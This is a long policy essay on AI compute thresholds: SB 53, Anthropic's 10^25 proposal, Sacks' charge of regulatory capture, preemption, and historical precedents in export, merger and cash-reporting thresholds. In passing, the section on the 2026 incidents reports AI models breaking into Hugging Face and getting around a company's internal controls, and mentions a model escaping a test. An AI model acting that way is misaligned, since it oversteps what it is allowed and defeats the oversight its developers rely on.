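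Kaplan's figures also suggest why GPT-4.5 fell behind OpenAI's reasoning models, which gained more from reinforcement learning than GPT-4.5 gained from its larger scale. GPT-4.5's pre-training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text, was 0.876, clearly better than the 0.902 to 0.904 of GPT-4o, o1 and o3. Scaling laws predict this improvement from the extra compute. Kaplan was arguing against a limit on pre-training loss, but a compute threshold can also miss the gains from reinforcement learning.

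Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*, which generally approved of the law, had warned that a static threshold would both miss newer models of equal power and keep flagging older, less efficient ones. It assumed that algorithmic efficiency doubles every 16 months. At that rate, a tenfold margin over the threshold would last almost four and a half years. Most of the recent estimates put the doubling time at less than 16 months, so the gap may open sooner than that.

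Changing the threshold would reduce one error and increase the other. A threshold of 10^25 operations, which Anthropic has proposed since June, would cover every model in the table. That would remove the reversal between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.5, but also any distinction between GPT-4o, at 127, and o3, at 149. It might add only a moderate number of models. In Kumar and Manning's forecast for 2028, lowering the threshold tenfold only about doubles the count. But they made that forecast before Anthropic's disclosure, and the increase would be larger if many developers now train models with between 10^25 and 10^26 operations.

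## Who wants the threshold moved, and who wants it left alone?

Since June 2026, Anthropic has asked lawmakers to lower the compute threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 operations. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House adviser on AI, has led the public case against the change. To get it, Anthropic needs a sponsor, a majority in both houses of a legislature, and usually the signature of a governor or president. If any of these steps fails, the threshold stays at 10^26, so those who prefer that figure never have to defend it.

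This advantage should be larger when the rule is a compute threshold. A pension has millions of recipients, who notice when it shrinks, but nobody receives a payment from a compute threshold. A small circle of legislators, researchers and company lobbyists settled on 10^26, and a voter who worries about AI has no easy way to tell whether that is too high. On this reasoning, disputes about the law's scope should attract little attention, and organized companies should win them. That describes 2025 fairly well, but 2026 much less.

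### How the scope of SB 53 narrowed in committee

California legislators narrowed SB 53 while it was passing its committees easily. A July 2025 committee analysis (California Assembly, 2025) records a 12–0 vote in the Judiciary Committee and notes that the state Chamber of Commerce and a coalition of technology trade groups opposed the bill unless legislators amended it. The committee added a $100 million revenue condition to the definition of a large developer to avoid overburdening smaller start-ups.

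Legislators then made more concessions. According to a later California State Assembly analysis, they raised the revenue condition to $500 million, dropped independent audits that would have started in 2030, and excluded models below the compute threshold. They also removed the attorney general's power to adjust the definition of a covered developer.

None of these changes altered the 10^26 figure, but they made more of the law depend on it and removed the quickest way to revise it. Even if the opponents did not want an outdated threshold, they wanted a narrow law with predictable scope, and a fixed number that only the legislature can change provides one.

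When Anthropic endorsed the bill in September 2025, it called the 10^26 threshold an acceptable starting point but warned that the number might not cover some powerful models. The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"* reports that Anthropic was the only major AI company to support the bill publicly, while OpenAI said after the bill passed that it could "live with it". Reason Foundation expected the threshold to need repeated updates, and left open whether the Department of Technology's yearly recommendations would persuade the legislature.

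### Anthropic's proposal for 10^25

In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) published a framework for regulating advanced AI, written mainly for the federal government. It would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI, adjusted for inflation, or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

Covered developers would publish a safety framework, a risk report every six months, and a system card for each model that is materially more capable than their earlier ones in a dangerous field. They would also hire an independent evaluator, run a security program, and report serious incidents within 15 days. A government agency would review the coverage criteria at least once a year. The proposal acknowledges that the compute needed to train a dangerous model may fall, and that a threshold based on capabilities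 may eventually make sense.

The table applies SB 53 and the June framework to four imaginary developers. Its last column shows a threshold of 10^25 with no financial condition.

| Developer | SB 53 | June framework | 10^25 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large company; biggest run 2 × 10^26, most models at 5 × 10^25 | Company covered, but most models need no report | Company and most models covered | Company and most models covered |
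| Large company; biggest run 5 × 10^25 | Not covered | Covered | Covered |
| Start-up with $50 million in revenue and $400 million in AI spending; biggest run 5 × 10^25 | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |
| The same start-up; biggest run 2 × 10^26 | Lighter duties | Not covered | Covered |

The last row shows that Anthropic's June framework would exempt some developers that SB 53 covers. California's lighter duties apply to every developer above 10^26 operations, whatever its revenue, while Anthropic's would apply only to those with a large business or a large research budget. If Congress adopted the framework's conditions and displaced the state laws, a small company with a very large model would have fewer duties than it has now.

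Anthropic next showed congressional offices a confidential draft bill under which independent evaluators, registered with the Commerce Department, would periodically examine large developers and their models. Politico broke the story on October 16, and Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarizes it. A company spokesperson said the bill represented the proposals in the June framework. The next day Sacks attacked it in a post headed "Is 10²⁵ FLOPs Still the Frontier?", which 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reproduces in part. He wrote that the bill "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley".

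That depends on the financial condition, which the public accounts of the draft leave unclear. Bot Mutiny and TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) describe when the government could block a model, but not how large a developer must be before the bill applies. If the draft copies the June framework, the start-ups in the table have no obligations under the bill.

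The newsletter writer thezvi, in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, describes the draft as the FRONTIER Act with changes in both directions. That bill's financial conditions only decide who has the heavier duties. If Anthropic's draft kept that structure and lowered the compute threshold, Sacks would be right that start-ups could face some obligations, though not the heavier ones.

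### Would a lower line reach start-ups?

Sacks addressed the subject again on November 30, saying that leading models take roughly 10^27 operations, a hundred times the proposed threshold, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). A rule meant for those models would therefore cover much less capable ones, and the cost would burden small firms more than rich ones.

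The comparison with 10^27 is weaker than it seems, because McCandlish's disclosure four days later put most of the Claude models of 2026 below 10^26. The largest runs may well have reached 10^27, but some models that advanced the frontier used less than a tenth of that. Setting the threshold below the largest runs also helps if the law is supposed to keep covering an ability after others learn to reproduce it. If the compute needed falls tenfold a year, an ability that first took 10^27 operations will still take more than 10^26 for one year and more than 10^25 for two.

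Sacks has a stronger case when he says "eventually". A run of 10^25 operations costs about $14 million, a tenth as much as one of 10^26, and would cost less than $4 million in four years if chip prices keep falling at their past rate. Many venture-backed companies could afford that, so a threshold of 10^25 with no other conditions would come to cover developers that nobody considers leading.

Small developers also have reason to fear fixed costs. Suppose the duties cost $10 million a year whatever the company's size. That is 20 percent of revenue for a company earning $50 million, 2 percent for one earning $500 million, and 0.1 percent for one earning $10 billion. The financial condition in Anthropic's framework would exempt the first company. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, argued in October 2025 that simple rules with thresholds protecting start-ups could benefit everyone in the industry.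 The federal draft of June 2026 also had a revenue condition, set at $500 million, and the law firm McGuireWoods expected its mandatory duties to affect only a relatively small number of leading developers.

A revenue condition also becomes outdated, although more slowly than a compute threshold. Anthropic would adjust its proposed $500 million threshold for inflation, but successful AI companies grow much faster than prices. A company that triples its AI revenue every year goes from $50 million to $500 million in just over two years. Most companies that grow this much will be able to afford a safety report, so the over-coverage is mild.

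The rules for modified models could cause more trouble. Meta used 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train Llama 3.1 405B, whose weights anyone can download. If a law counted that compute against every company that fine-tuned the model, each of them would pass 10^25 without a large training run of its own. The June framework would still not cover most of them because they are too small, but it might cover a software company with $500 million in AI revenue. To answer Sacks, a drafter could state that the original developer's compute does not count, or adopt something like the EU's one-third rule.

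Defenders of open-weight models have a related worry. Wilcox (2026), in *Claude's cultish creators see AI doom*, argues that Anthropic depends on keeping its models closed and expensive, and that open models are its worst threat because small firms can build on them without paying. A threshold of 10^25 would miss some strong open models, since DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp took an estimated 3.8 × 10^24 operations, and Llama's developer is one of the richest companies in the world, so the problem lies more in the duties than in the number. Anthropic's framework would have developers protect their model weights from theft, and in extreme cases an agency could require them to restrict access to a released model. Those duties suit a company that keeps its weights private, but it is hard to see how one that publishes them could comply with an order to restrict access.

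### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture occurs when a company shapes public rules to serve its own interests. Sacks accused Anthropic of this in October 2025 over its support for SB 53, and he has repeated the charge since. In a September 2026 post, quoted at length in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026), he said that Anthropic and OpenAI already had a duopoly. He added that they could slow down if their unreleased models were too dangerous, and that they did not need evaluators to police competitors "who aren't even at the frontier". In remarks that appear in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, objected that only companies with large legal departments can cope with such rules, so the incumbents would end up writing them and keeping others out. An analysis from Fudan University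 in Shanghai states the milder view that Anthropic's proposals cannot be separated entirely from its commercial interests.

For this to work through the compute threshold, a lower number would have to burden Anthropic's competitors more than Anthropic. But according to IT之家, McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most other developers, because he believes it trains more efficiently and so has more models between the two figures.

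His reasoning is sound but incomplete. A high compute threshold favors efficient developers because their strong models stay below it while equally strong models from less efficient competitors exceed it. But if Anthropic wanted to keep that advantage, it could have said nothing, since outsiders had been overestimating its compute. Instead it disclosed information it had treated as a trade secret.

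But the number of newly covered models is a poor measure of the burden on a company. Anthropic already publishes system cards for small models, and when it endorsed SB 53 it described the law's requirements as practices that it and many other developers already followed. Covering five more Claude models might add little work. A large competitor that publishes less and trains its best model with 5 × 10^25 operations would have to set up its compliance from scratch. McCandlish also has no access to other companies' training totals, so the claim that his own company would bear the largest burden is an informed guess.

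The draft bill's other terms are better evidence of self-interest. The government could block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington for the order, and no other agency could suspend a model. Developers could pay their own evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the result.

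Anthropic had a recent reason to want limits of this kind. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* reports that federal export restrictions cut off access to two of Anthropic's models from June 12 to the end of the month. Anthony Cimino, who runs the company's federal affairs team, says the draft would leave export controls and other national security powers in place. He argues that the judge's role guards against abuse while still allowing quick action in an emergency.

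The evidence for capture is fairly strong on who may stop a model and weak on where the threshold should be. Licensing can also protect incumbents, but that is not a reason to have no rules. Sacks had accused Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices that issue driver's licenses. In August, Kahn (2026) replied in *David Sacks accuses Anthropic's Dario Amodei* that licensing does not necessarily lead to capture, and that plenty of industries do well under safety regulation.

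### What the incidents of 2026 changed

A rule that drifts usually stays off the agenda, but SB 53 was back on it within eight months. In August 2026, after OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, the company asked California to strengthen the law it had earlier only tolerated. It wanted monitoring during training, and stronger cybersecurity throughout a model's development to stop models from getting around a company's internal controls. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* notes that the company presented state laws as a possible basis for a national standard.

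OpenAI's statement did not mention the compute threshold. Khan (2026), in *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, explains that OpenAI called the approach in its June proposal for federal legislation "reverse federalism", meaning that Congress would write recent and pending state laws into federal law. California, New York and Illinois all chose 10^26, so a federal law based on theirs would probably repeat it. This doesn't show that OpenAI wants to keep the number, but its silence has the effect of keeping it.

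Governor Newsom's September order and the November report also left the threshold unchanged. Xavier Becerra, who won the election to succeed him, has promised to move quickly on legislation after taking office in January 2027. *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that he called the recommendations a starting point and said that companies should not grade their own safety. Several advocacy groups praised the report's plans for independent testing, emergency shutdown powers and limits on AI systems that design their successors. The remedies that attract support address dangers people can picture, such as a model escaping from a test, and the risk from a model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations is harder to picture.

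The incidents therefore reopened debate over the law but not over the compute threshold, at least until McCandlish linked the two in December. This is consistent with policy drift, but drift does not predict that a company with most of its models below the threshold would be the one asking to lower it.

American health insurers backed the 2010 reform partly because they feared what might come instead, and Anthropic may support a lower threshold for a similar reason. TechSpot mentions a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders that would ban superintelligence and send violators to prison for 20 years, and thezvi reports that eight states suing OpenAI have asked a court to stop it from testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. Given these possibilities and the June export restrictions, a predictable federal law that covers more Claude models could look like a reasonable trade. This is an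 inference about motives, and Anthropic's stated reason, that the old threshold misses dangerous models, fits the facts equally well.

Opponents of regulation have also lost some of their financial advantage. Meta took back $25 million of the $65 million it had put into the midterm elections, according to reporting that thezvi cites.

### How federal preemption could freeze the number

The clause on state laws may affect threshold updates more than any other part of Anthropic's draft. It would displace some state rules on public disclosure of risks, outside evaluation and incident reporting, which are most of the duties that the state compute thresholds trigger. California could still write 10^25 into SB 53 after such a law passed, but the change would mainly extend the protection for employees who report dangers, because the draft leaves whistleblower laws to the states.

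The June federal draft from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan would have had a similar effect for three years. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* concludes that the draft's preemption clause could displace all three state laws on frontier developers, though not laws of general application. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI thought the draft was the best federal framework anyone had proposed, but harmful on balance because of its sweeping preemption (Bullock 2026, *Congress Should Do Something*).

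If the compute needed for a capability falls threefold a year, one that takes 10^27 operations when the federal law passes would take about 4 × 10^25 three years later, when the states regained their powers. If it falls tenfold a year, 10^24 would be enough. Politico reported that the FRONTIER Act would also preempt some state laws, and that bill would let the responsible official raise the threshold but never lower it. Together, these clauses would leave only Congress able to respond to algorithmic progress. American labor law has long worked this way. Congress has not overhauled the National Labor Relations Act since 1959, and states cannot write their own rules for collective bargaining in private firms.

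Preemption could also speed up an update. A federal law with a threshold of 10^25 would replace three outdated state figures without each legislature having to act, and developers would avoid the conflicting definitions that worry Reason Foundation. But once the federal number became outdated, no state could go further.

Anthropic's position on preemption has changed. In June, its framework called for Congress to preempt state law only narrowly, and only alongside a rigorous federal system. Its October draft bill preempted state law broadly enough that thezvi called it unacceptable, arguing that a company circulating a bill has already shown what compromise it would accept. Cimino replied that the company would revise the clause to give states a clearer role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a developer's ability to shut down a model. By November 30, Amodei was asking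 for a federal minimum that states could exceed, as InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports. An outdated federal threshold would then matter less, because California could adopt a lower one. But any bill that passes has to satisfy members of Congress who want something in return for regulating AI, and Cimino says some of them want a limit on regulation elsewhere.

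### What the November elections changed

Democrats won at least 250 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate in November 2026, according to Wiblin, who thinks AI was perhaps the fourth or fifth most important reason. He cites polls in which four in five Americans want safety rules even if they slow AI down, and 67 percent say AI is advancing too quickly, while 2 percent say too slowly. The Business Times' *'Beyond our control'* also says that the elections and growing public concern have made safety legislation more likely.

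A bill needs 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, so if every Democrat supports it, four Republicans must join them. Wiblin thinks that is probably possible. But President Trump opposes binding rules, and overriding his veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House, so the bill would need 11 Republican senators and about 40 Republican representatives. Wiblin doubts that many would vote for strong rules without another incident at least as shocking as the break-in at Hugging Face.

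He is more hopeful about smaller measures with support in both parties, such as protecting model weights from theft, and about bills that a president can hardly refuse to sign, such as the annual defense bill. In December, negotiators were discussing AI provisions for that bill, but these concern exports of chips and other technology and would not change compute thresholds. The FRONTIER Act will lapse when the present Congress ends in early January, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in a House that Democrats control. Its drafters could then reconsider both the 10^26 figure and the rule that lets an agency raise it but not lower it.

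California can change its threshold more easily, since its legislature and new governor do not need the president's signature. They could do it with one line in a bill they intend to pass anyway, although New York and Illinois would then have a different definition until they made the same change. The Department of Technology's first yearly review of the law's definitions also falls in 2027. If the department recommends a lower figure and legislators add new duties to SB 53 while leaving 10^26 in place, they will have known of the problem and declined an available remedy, which meets the third part of the test for drift.

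## What happened to older fixed thresholds in other laws?

The oldest compute threshold in AI law dates from 2023, so there is little evidence yet of what lawmakers do once such a number is badly out of date. Three American thresholds in other laws have longer histories. Officials often raised the limit on the speed of computers that companies could export without a license. Congress raised the threshold for reporting mergers after 24 years. The Treasury did not raise the threshold above which banks had to report cash transactions for more than half a century.

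### A speed limit on exported computers

The United States restricts exports of fast computers because foreign governments can use them to design weapons, break codes and manage battles. Until 2006 the Commerce Department ranked computers by a single measure of speed, millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). AI laws use thresholds based on the total operations in a training run instead, but engineers keep making both kinds of threshold easier to reach.

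In 1992, a computer above 195 MTOPS needed an export license, according to the Congressional Research Service report *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006). By January 1996, officials had raised the limit and sorted countries into four tiers. Tier 3 consisted of about 50 countries that officials considered a concern, including China, Russia, India and Israel. Exporters needed a license to sell machines above 2,000 MTOPS to military buyers in those countries, or above 7,000 MTOPS to civilian buyers.

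Congress added a second check in November 1997, in the defense authorization act for 1998. Anyone exporting a computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a tier 3 country first had to notify the Commerce Department, which had 24 hours to pass the notice to the Defense, Energy and State departments and the arms control agency. If any of them objected in writing within ten days, the exporter needed a license.

The president could change the 2,000 figure, but only after sending Congress a report on whether other countries already sold such machines, what military uses they had, and how those uses would affect national security. The new level took effect 180 days later, and Congress did not have to vote on it.

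This produced two sets of limits. The executive branch could raise the license level for civilian buyers at once, but it could raise the notice level only after a delay. So for a time, an exporter could sell some machines without a license but still had to give notice of the sale and wait ten days. According to *Export Controls* (1999), a report by the audit agency of Congress, then called the General Accounting Office (GAO), the government approved 4,092 high-performance computers for tier 3 countries from November 1997 to August 1999, and only 141 of them required a license.

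### Ordinary computers catch up

GAO's 1999 report shows how quickly 2,000 MTOPS had become ordinary. In October of that year, manufacturers rated a computer with a single AMD Athlon processor at 2,130 MTOPS and one with a single Motorola G4 at 2,469. A machine with four Intel Xeon chips reached 4,584. A rule that Congress had written for high-performance computers now covered machines with one mass-produced chip. Motorola expected its G4 to reach 4,630 by the following July, nearly double its October figure, so a 180-day delay was long for the industry.

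President Clinton had announced the first increase in July 1999. Officials set the new limits close to the performance manufacturers expected from machines with four and eight Intel processors a year later. The table gives the limits for tier 3 countries, in MTOPS.

| Announced | License needed for civilian buyers above | License needed for military buyers above | Notice needed above | Notice level in force from |
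|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 1996; notice added by Congress in November 1997 | 7,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 | November 1997 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 6,500 | 6,500 | January 2000 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | 12,500 | 12,500 | August 2000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 | 28,000 | February 2001 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 | 85,000 | March 2001 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 | 190,000 | March 2002 |

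According to a March 2000 rule in the Federal Register, the administration had promised in July 1999 to review the limits every six months. But the waiting period was about as long as the interval between reviews, so each new notice level was nearly out of date when it took effect. The 6,500 level took effect on January 23, 2000, and nine days later the president announced its replacement, 12,500. He announced the 28,000 level on August 3, eleven days before the 12,500 level took effect.

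The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to License Exception CTP* (2000) shows a mismatch between the license and notice thresholds for computer exports. From October 2000, sellers could export a computer of up to 28,000 MTOPS (million theoretical operations per second) to any tier 3 buyer without a license, but until February 26, 2001, they still had to give notice of anything above 12,500.

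In 1999, five Democratic senators introduced *S 1483*, which would have cut the delay from 180 days to 30. In October 2000, Congress settled on 60 days, but only for new reports. McLoughlin and Fergusson give the old period as 120 days, but that was the wait for removing a country from tier 3. The notices of 2000 all apply 180 days to changes in the level.

Clinton (2001) gave notice of the 85,000 level on January 18, in *Letter to Congressional Leaders Reporting on Actions Concerning Digital Computer Exports*, while the 28,000 level was still in the waiting period required by the old rule. The shorter wait applied to this second change, so the 28,000 level was in force for only about three weeks before 85,000 replaced it.

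Under the three-part test for drift, most of this was delay, because the updates eventually arrived. Each came months late, whereas Congress had left the minimum wage unchanged for fifteen years.

### Machines that the limit missed

Raising the limit on individual machines also could not stop users from linking many modest computers into a cluster that works on one problem. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) reports that people had built clusters of about 70,000 MTOPS from readily available parts when the license level was 28,000. A research center in Bangalore, in a tier 3 country, had its own cluster. The limit thus covered some ordinary machines but missed faster systems built from uncontrolled ones, much as a compute threshold can cover a weak model and miss a strong one.

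Clusters were a partial substitute for stand-alone high-performance computers. Officials at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory told GAO that running a cluster was harder than building it, because without a manufacturer's software people had to schedule jobs and move data by hand. In October 2001, a Defense Department analysis also concluded that a cluster did not match a stand-alone machine. But in 2002 the State Department argued that, because of clusters, governments could no longer control high-performance computers effectively.

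GAO also thought MTOPS had become a poor measure because it worked poorly for new processor designs and clusters. The Commerce Department's technical advisers examined three replacements, but none solved the cluster problem. Supporters of MTOPS answered that it was a standard everybody knew how to apply, and that an imperfect measure was better than none.

### From military danger to market supply

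The 1997 act required three findings, but in practice the administration relied on one. Its July 1999 report discussed whether buyers could get fast machines elsewhere and what military uses the machines had. On the third subject, the effect on national security, the report described the economic importance of the American computer industry. The report concluded that no limit could separate computers with significant military uses from those without, and that the old levels had to be dropped because machines in that range were too common to control.

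Officials could defend that answer, since a limit on something everyone can buy achieves little. But it changed the purpose of the limit, which makes this case closer to conversion than to drift. Congress had wanted to restrict computers that were dangerous in the wrong hands, but the executive branch set the limit according to which computers it could still keep out of those hands.

The last increase, to 190,000 MTOPS, shows how far the two questions had separated. According to GAO's *Export Controls* (2002), the increase began with a letter from an industry group, the Computer Coalition for Responsible Exports. The president's report to Congress predicted that servers with 32 Intel Itanium processors, which came close to 190,000 MTOPS, would be widely available in early 2002, and it named ten companies as producers. GAO contacted all ten and found that only one, Unisys, was making such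 a machine. Some planned to start in 2003 or later, and others had no plans to make one.

There was also no evidence that the old limit was blocking a large export market. In 2001 the Commerce Department received 16 license applications for computers at or above 85,000 MTOPS and approved all but one. Senior officials said the department lacked the resources for a formal study of foreign supply.

However, GAO had evidence of military value. A 2001 report from the Energy Department's nuclear security agency concluded that an effective 10,000 MTOPS or more would significantly help Chinese designers find gaps in their weapons programs. The new limit was 19 times that level. The Commerce Department rejected GAO's criticism and said it had reviewed the matter thoroughly. The State Department accepted that the report justifying the new limit had shortcomings but denied that they undermined the decision.

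By then the limit was 16 to 32 times the speed of most new desktop computers, which McLoughlin and Fergusson put at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS in 2004. Between late 1999 and 2004, the notice level rose 95-fold, while the top of the desktop range rose about fivefold. The rule was about servers, so desktops are the wrong comparison, and part of the increase made up for earlier delay. Still, after the limit had lagged behind the market, officials raised it beyond what their own evidence supported.

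The increase also put the US threshold above the 28,000 still agreed under the Wassenaar Arrangement, then a group of 33 countries that coordinated controls on goods with military uses. American firms could therefore sell some machines without the licenses their foreign competitors needed. The partners later adopted the American figure, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *High Performance Computer Update* (2003) brought the new Wassenaar level into US rules that December.

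### A new measure in 2006

Changing the threshold's unit took much longer than changing its number. A 1995 study for the Commerce and Defense Departments called MTOPS a poor basis for export controls. In January 2001 President Clinton recommended that his successor seek repeal of the 1997 provisions, and in 2002 the Commerce Department said that replacing MTOPS would require a change in the statute. The House rejected repeal in May 2003 by 217 to 207.

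The executive branch eventually changed the measure, MTOPS, without a new statute. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) explains why. MTOPS counted the short, simple operations that cheap chips performed in bulk for sound and video, so it overstated those chips' value for scientific work by as much as a factor of two. It also rated ordinary machines as equal to vector supercomputers, which apply one instruction to many numbers at once and matter more for weapons research.

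The new measure, adjusted peak performance, counts only high-precision arithmetic and weights it by type of processor. The unit is the weighted teraflop, based on a trillion operations a second:

adjusted performance = weight × peak speed,

where the weight is 0.9 for vector processors and 0.3 for others. With the limit at 0.75, a vector machine needed a license above about 0.83 trillion operations a second, and an ordinary one only above 2.5 trillion. The 0.3 was a rough approximation of how the two types compared on real programs.

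The Wassenaar countries agreed to the change in December 2005. The president sent his report to Congress on February 3, 2006, and the rule took effect on April 24. By this time the rule affected very few sales. The bureau expected license applications for such computers to fall by about 90 percent, which meant only six fewer over six months. GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) found that the president's report again left out some of what the 1997 act required.

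The 1997 provisions still give the level in MTOPS, but presidents have treated the clause allowing a new performance level as permission to change the unit too. Obama later used the same procedure to raise the limit to 3.0 weighted teraflops. This second case of conversion kept the rule usable after Congress refused to repeal it.

While preparing the 2006 rule, officials also found an outdated threshold in an older clause. The clause exempted computers of 500 MTOPS or less from a requirement to tell Congress before licensing sales to sensitive buyers in countries that supported terrorism. After 1998 the national security controls started at 2,000 MTOPS, so no controlled computer could qualify for the exemption. Nobody had opposed changing the 500 MTOPS threshold, but it stayed in the regulations for eight more years because officials who raised the main limits "repeatedly overlooked" it.

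### Merger notification

The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976 requires companies to tell the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department about large mergers before completing them. The companies must then wait, usually 30 days, while the agencies decide whether to investigate. Congress set the main size threshold at $15 million and did not index it to inflation.

Consumer prices tripled between 1976 and 2000. In 1976 money, the threshold had fallen to

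$15 million × 56.9 / 172.2 = about $5 million,

using the same consumer price index as for the minimum wage. Whereas inflation weakened the minimum wage, it made this rule catch ever smaller deals. The agencies could exempt types of transaction that were unlikely to harm competition, and they did, but only Congress could raise the dollar figure.

Companies filed about 4,900 notifications in fiscal year 2000, after several years of a merger boom. In December 2000, Congress raised the threshold to $50 million, effective February 2001. Filings fell to about 2,400 in fiscal 2001 and about 1,200 in fiscal 2002. The higher threshold accounts for part of this fall, but the boom also ended in those years, so the totals alone do not show how much the threshold contributed.

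Filing fees had complicated the update because they helped pay for both agencies, and exempting thousands of small deals would have cut their budgets. To deal with this, Congress used the same law to replace the flat $45,000 fee with fees that rose to $280,000 for the largest deals. The new threshold was close to what inflation alone would have produced, since $15 million in 1976 was worth about $45 million in 2000.

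Congress also tied the threshold to gross national product, with yearly adjustments from 2005. By 2025 it had reached $126.4 million without another vote. If it had followed consumer prices since 2003, it would have been about $85 million. Gross national product rises with output as well as prices, so the threshold now exempts deals that are larger in real terms than those it exempted in 2003. This suits a law meant to catch mergers that are large relative to the economy, but it is less suited to a law about harm to local markets, because a $100 million merger can still leave a town with one hospital.

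### Cash reports

The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 let the executive branch set its main reporting threshold. In 1972 the Treasury required banks to report cash transactions above $10,000, so that investigators could trace the proceeds of crime. The Treasury could change the figure by regulation, without a vote in Congress.

At 2024 prices, the 1972 figure would be

$10,000 × 313.7 / 41.8 = about $75,000.

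A rule that once applied to deposits worth several new cars now applies to the sale of one used car. Banks and other businesses filed about 21 million reports in fiscal 2023, compared with 12 to 13 million a year in the early 2000s. Inflation explains part of the growth, as do a larger economy and an increase in the number of businesses that have to report.

The Treasury could have raised the threshold but had little reason to. Law enforcement agencies search the reports during investigations and have resisted losing them. Banks bear most of the cost, which is spread thinly over many institutions. When Congress wanted fewer reports in 1994, it told the Treasury to exempt more of the banks' established customers and left the threshold unchanged. In an anti-money-laundering law passed at the start of 2021, Congress asked for a review of the reporting thresholds.

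In 2025 the Treasury lowered the reporting threshold in a few places to look for drug-cartel money. It ordered check cashers and similar businesses in 30 postal codes along the Mexican border to report cash transactions above $200, and later raised that to $1,000. The Treasury had the authority to raise or lower the threshold, and it used that authority when investigators wanted more information. In October 2025 Republican senators proposed a national threshold of $30,000 with regular adjustments for inflation. After inflation, that would be worth about 40 percent of the original threshold.

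This is the clearest of the three cases under the test for drift. The text stayed the same while its effect grew, and anyone could calculate the change. The agency in charge had a simple remedy but did not use it.

### How the three compare with compute thresholds

| | Computer exports | Mergers | Cash reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who could change the number** | President, after a report to Congress | Congress | Treasury |
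| **How long it took** | Five increases from 1999 to 2002, each after a wait of two to six months | 24 years | No general increase in more than 50 years |
| **What prompted a change** | Faster chips and requests from manufacturers | Inflation and a merger boom | Investigators' requests, for local reductions |
| **How the rule had drifted** | Covered ordinary machines, but missed clusters | Covered small deals | Covers small sums |

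The power to update a threshold does not by itself explain these results. The Treasury had the most freedom to update and did so least, while presidents had to write reports and wait, yet raised the export limit five times in under three years. The cases differed more in whom an outdated threshold harmed. An outdated export limit could stop a manufacturer from selling its newest machine, and manufacturers had a coalition to complain for them, whereas a bank that files one more cash report loses a few minutes.

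In all three cases the main pressure was to relax the rule, because prices and processor speeds usually rise. Companies that wanted less regulation therefore asked for the change that would bring the number up to date. The same applies to a compute threshold that covers too many models. But correcting one that covers too few puts new duties on companies, and no regulated industry asked for that in the three precedents. Anthropic's request for 10^25 is therefore unusual. The cash orders of 2025 show that a government can lower a threshold when its own investigators want the information.

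Measurement is a bigger difference. The government publishes consumer prices every month, and a manufacturer could work out a computer's MTOPS from its design, so people argued more about how to respond to the figures than about whether they were right. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) lists progress in both hardware and algorithms among the obstacles to governing AI through compute, and recommends revisiting the controls periodically. But there is no official measure of progress in algorithms to use in such a review.

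The choice of index mattered fairly little for merger thresholds. After two decades, indexing to national output instead of prices had produced a threshold about one and a half times as high. The choice of efficiency estimate matters much more for compute thresholds. After three years, a threshold adjusted for a tenfold annual gain in efficiency would be 37 times lower than one adjusted for a threefold gain, and both rates are within the published range.

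## Can an agency keep a threshold current?

There is no official index of algorithmic progress, so someone has to judge when a compute threshold should move and how far. A legislature can delegate that job to an agency, which can then change the number without a new statute. The European Union has done this, and California came close twice. The main federal bill of 2026 would let an official raise the number but not lower it.

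### The EU's delegated act

The AI Act requires the European Commission to update the 10^25 threshold when the state of the art makes this necessary. The Commission's *Article 51* page refers to Article 97 for the procedure. The Commission consults experts from the member states and normally publishes a draft for four weeks of public comment. It then adopts the act and notifies Parliament and the Council, where national governments vote. Parliament and the Council each have three months to object and can extend that period by three more. If neither objects, the new threshold becomes law.

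Blocking the delegated act is hard. Parliament needs a majority of all its members (361 of 720), and the Council needs at least 20 of the 27 governments, representing at least 65 percent of the EU's population. If neither blocks it, the act takes effect, whereas a bill in the US Congress dies if nobody takes it up. The waiting periods total about four months, or seven with an extension. If the compute needed for a capability falls tenfold a year, it roughly halves in four months.

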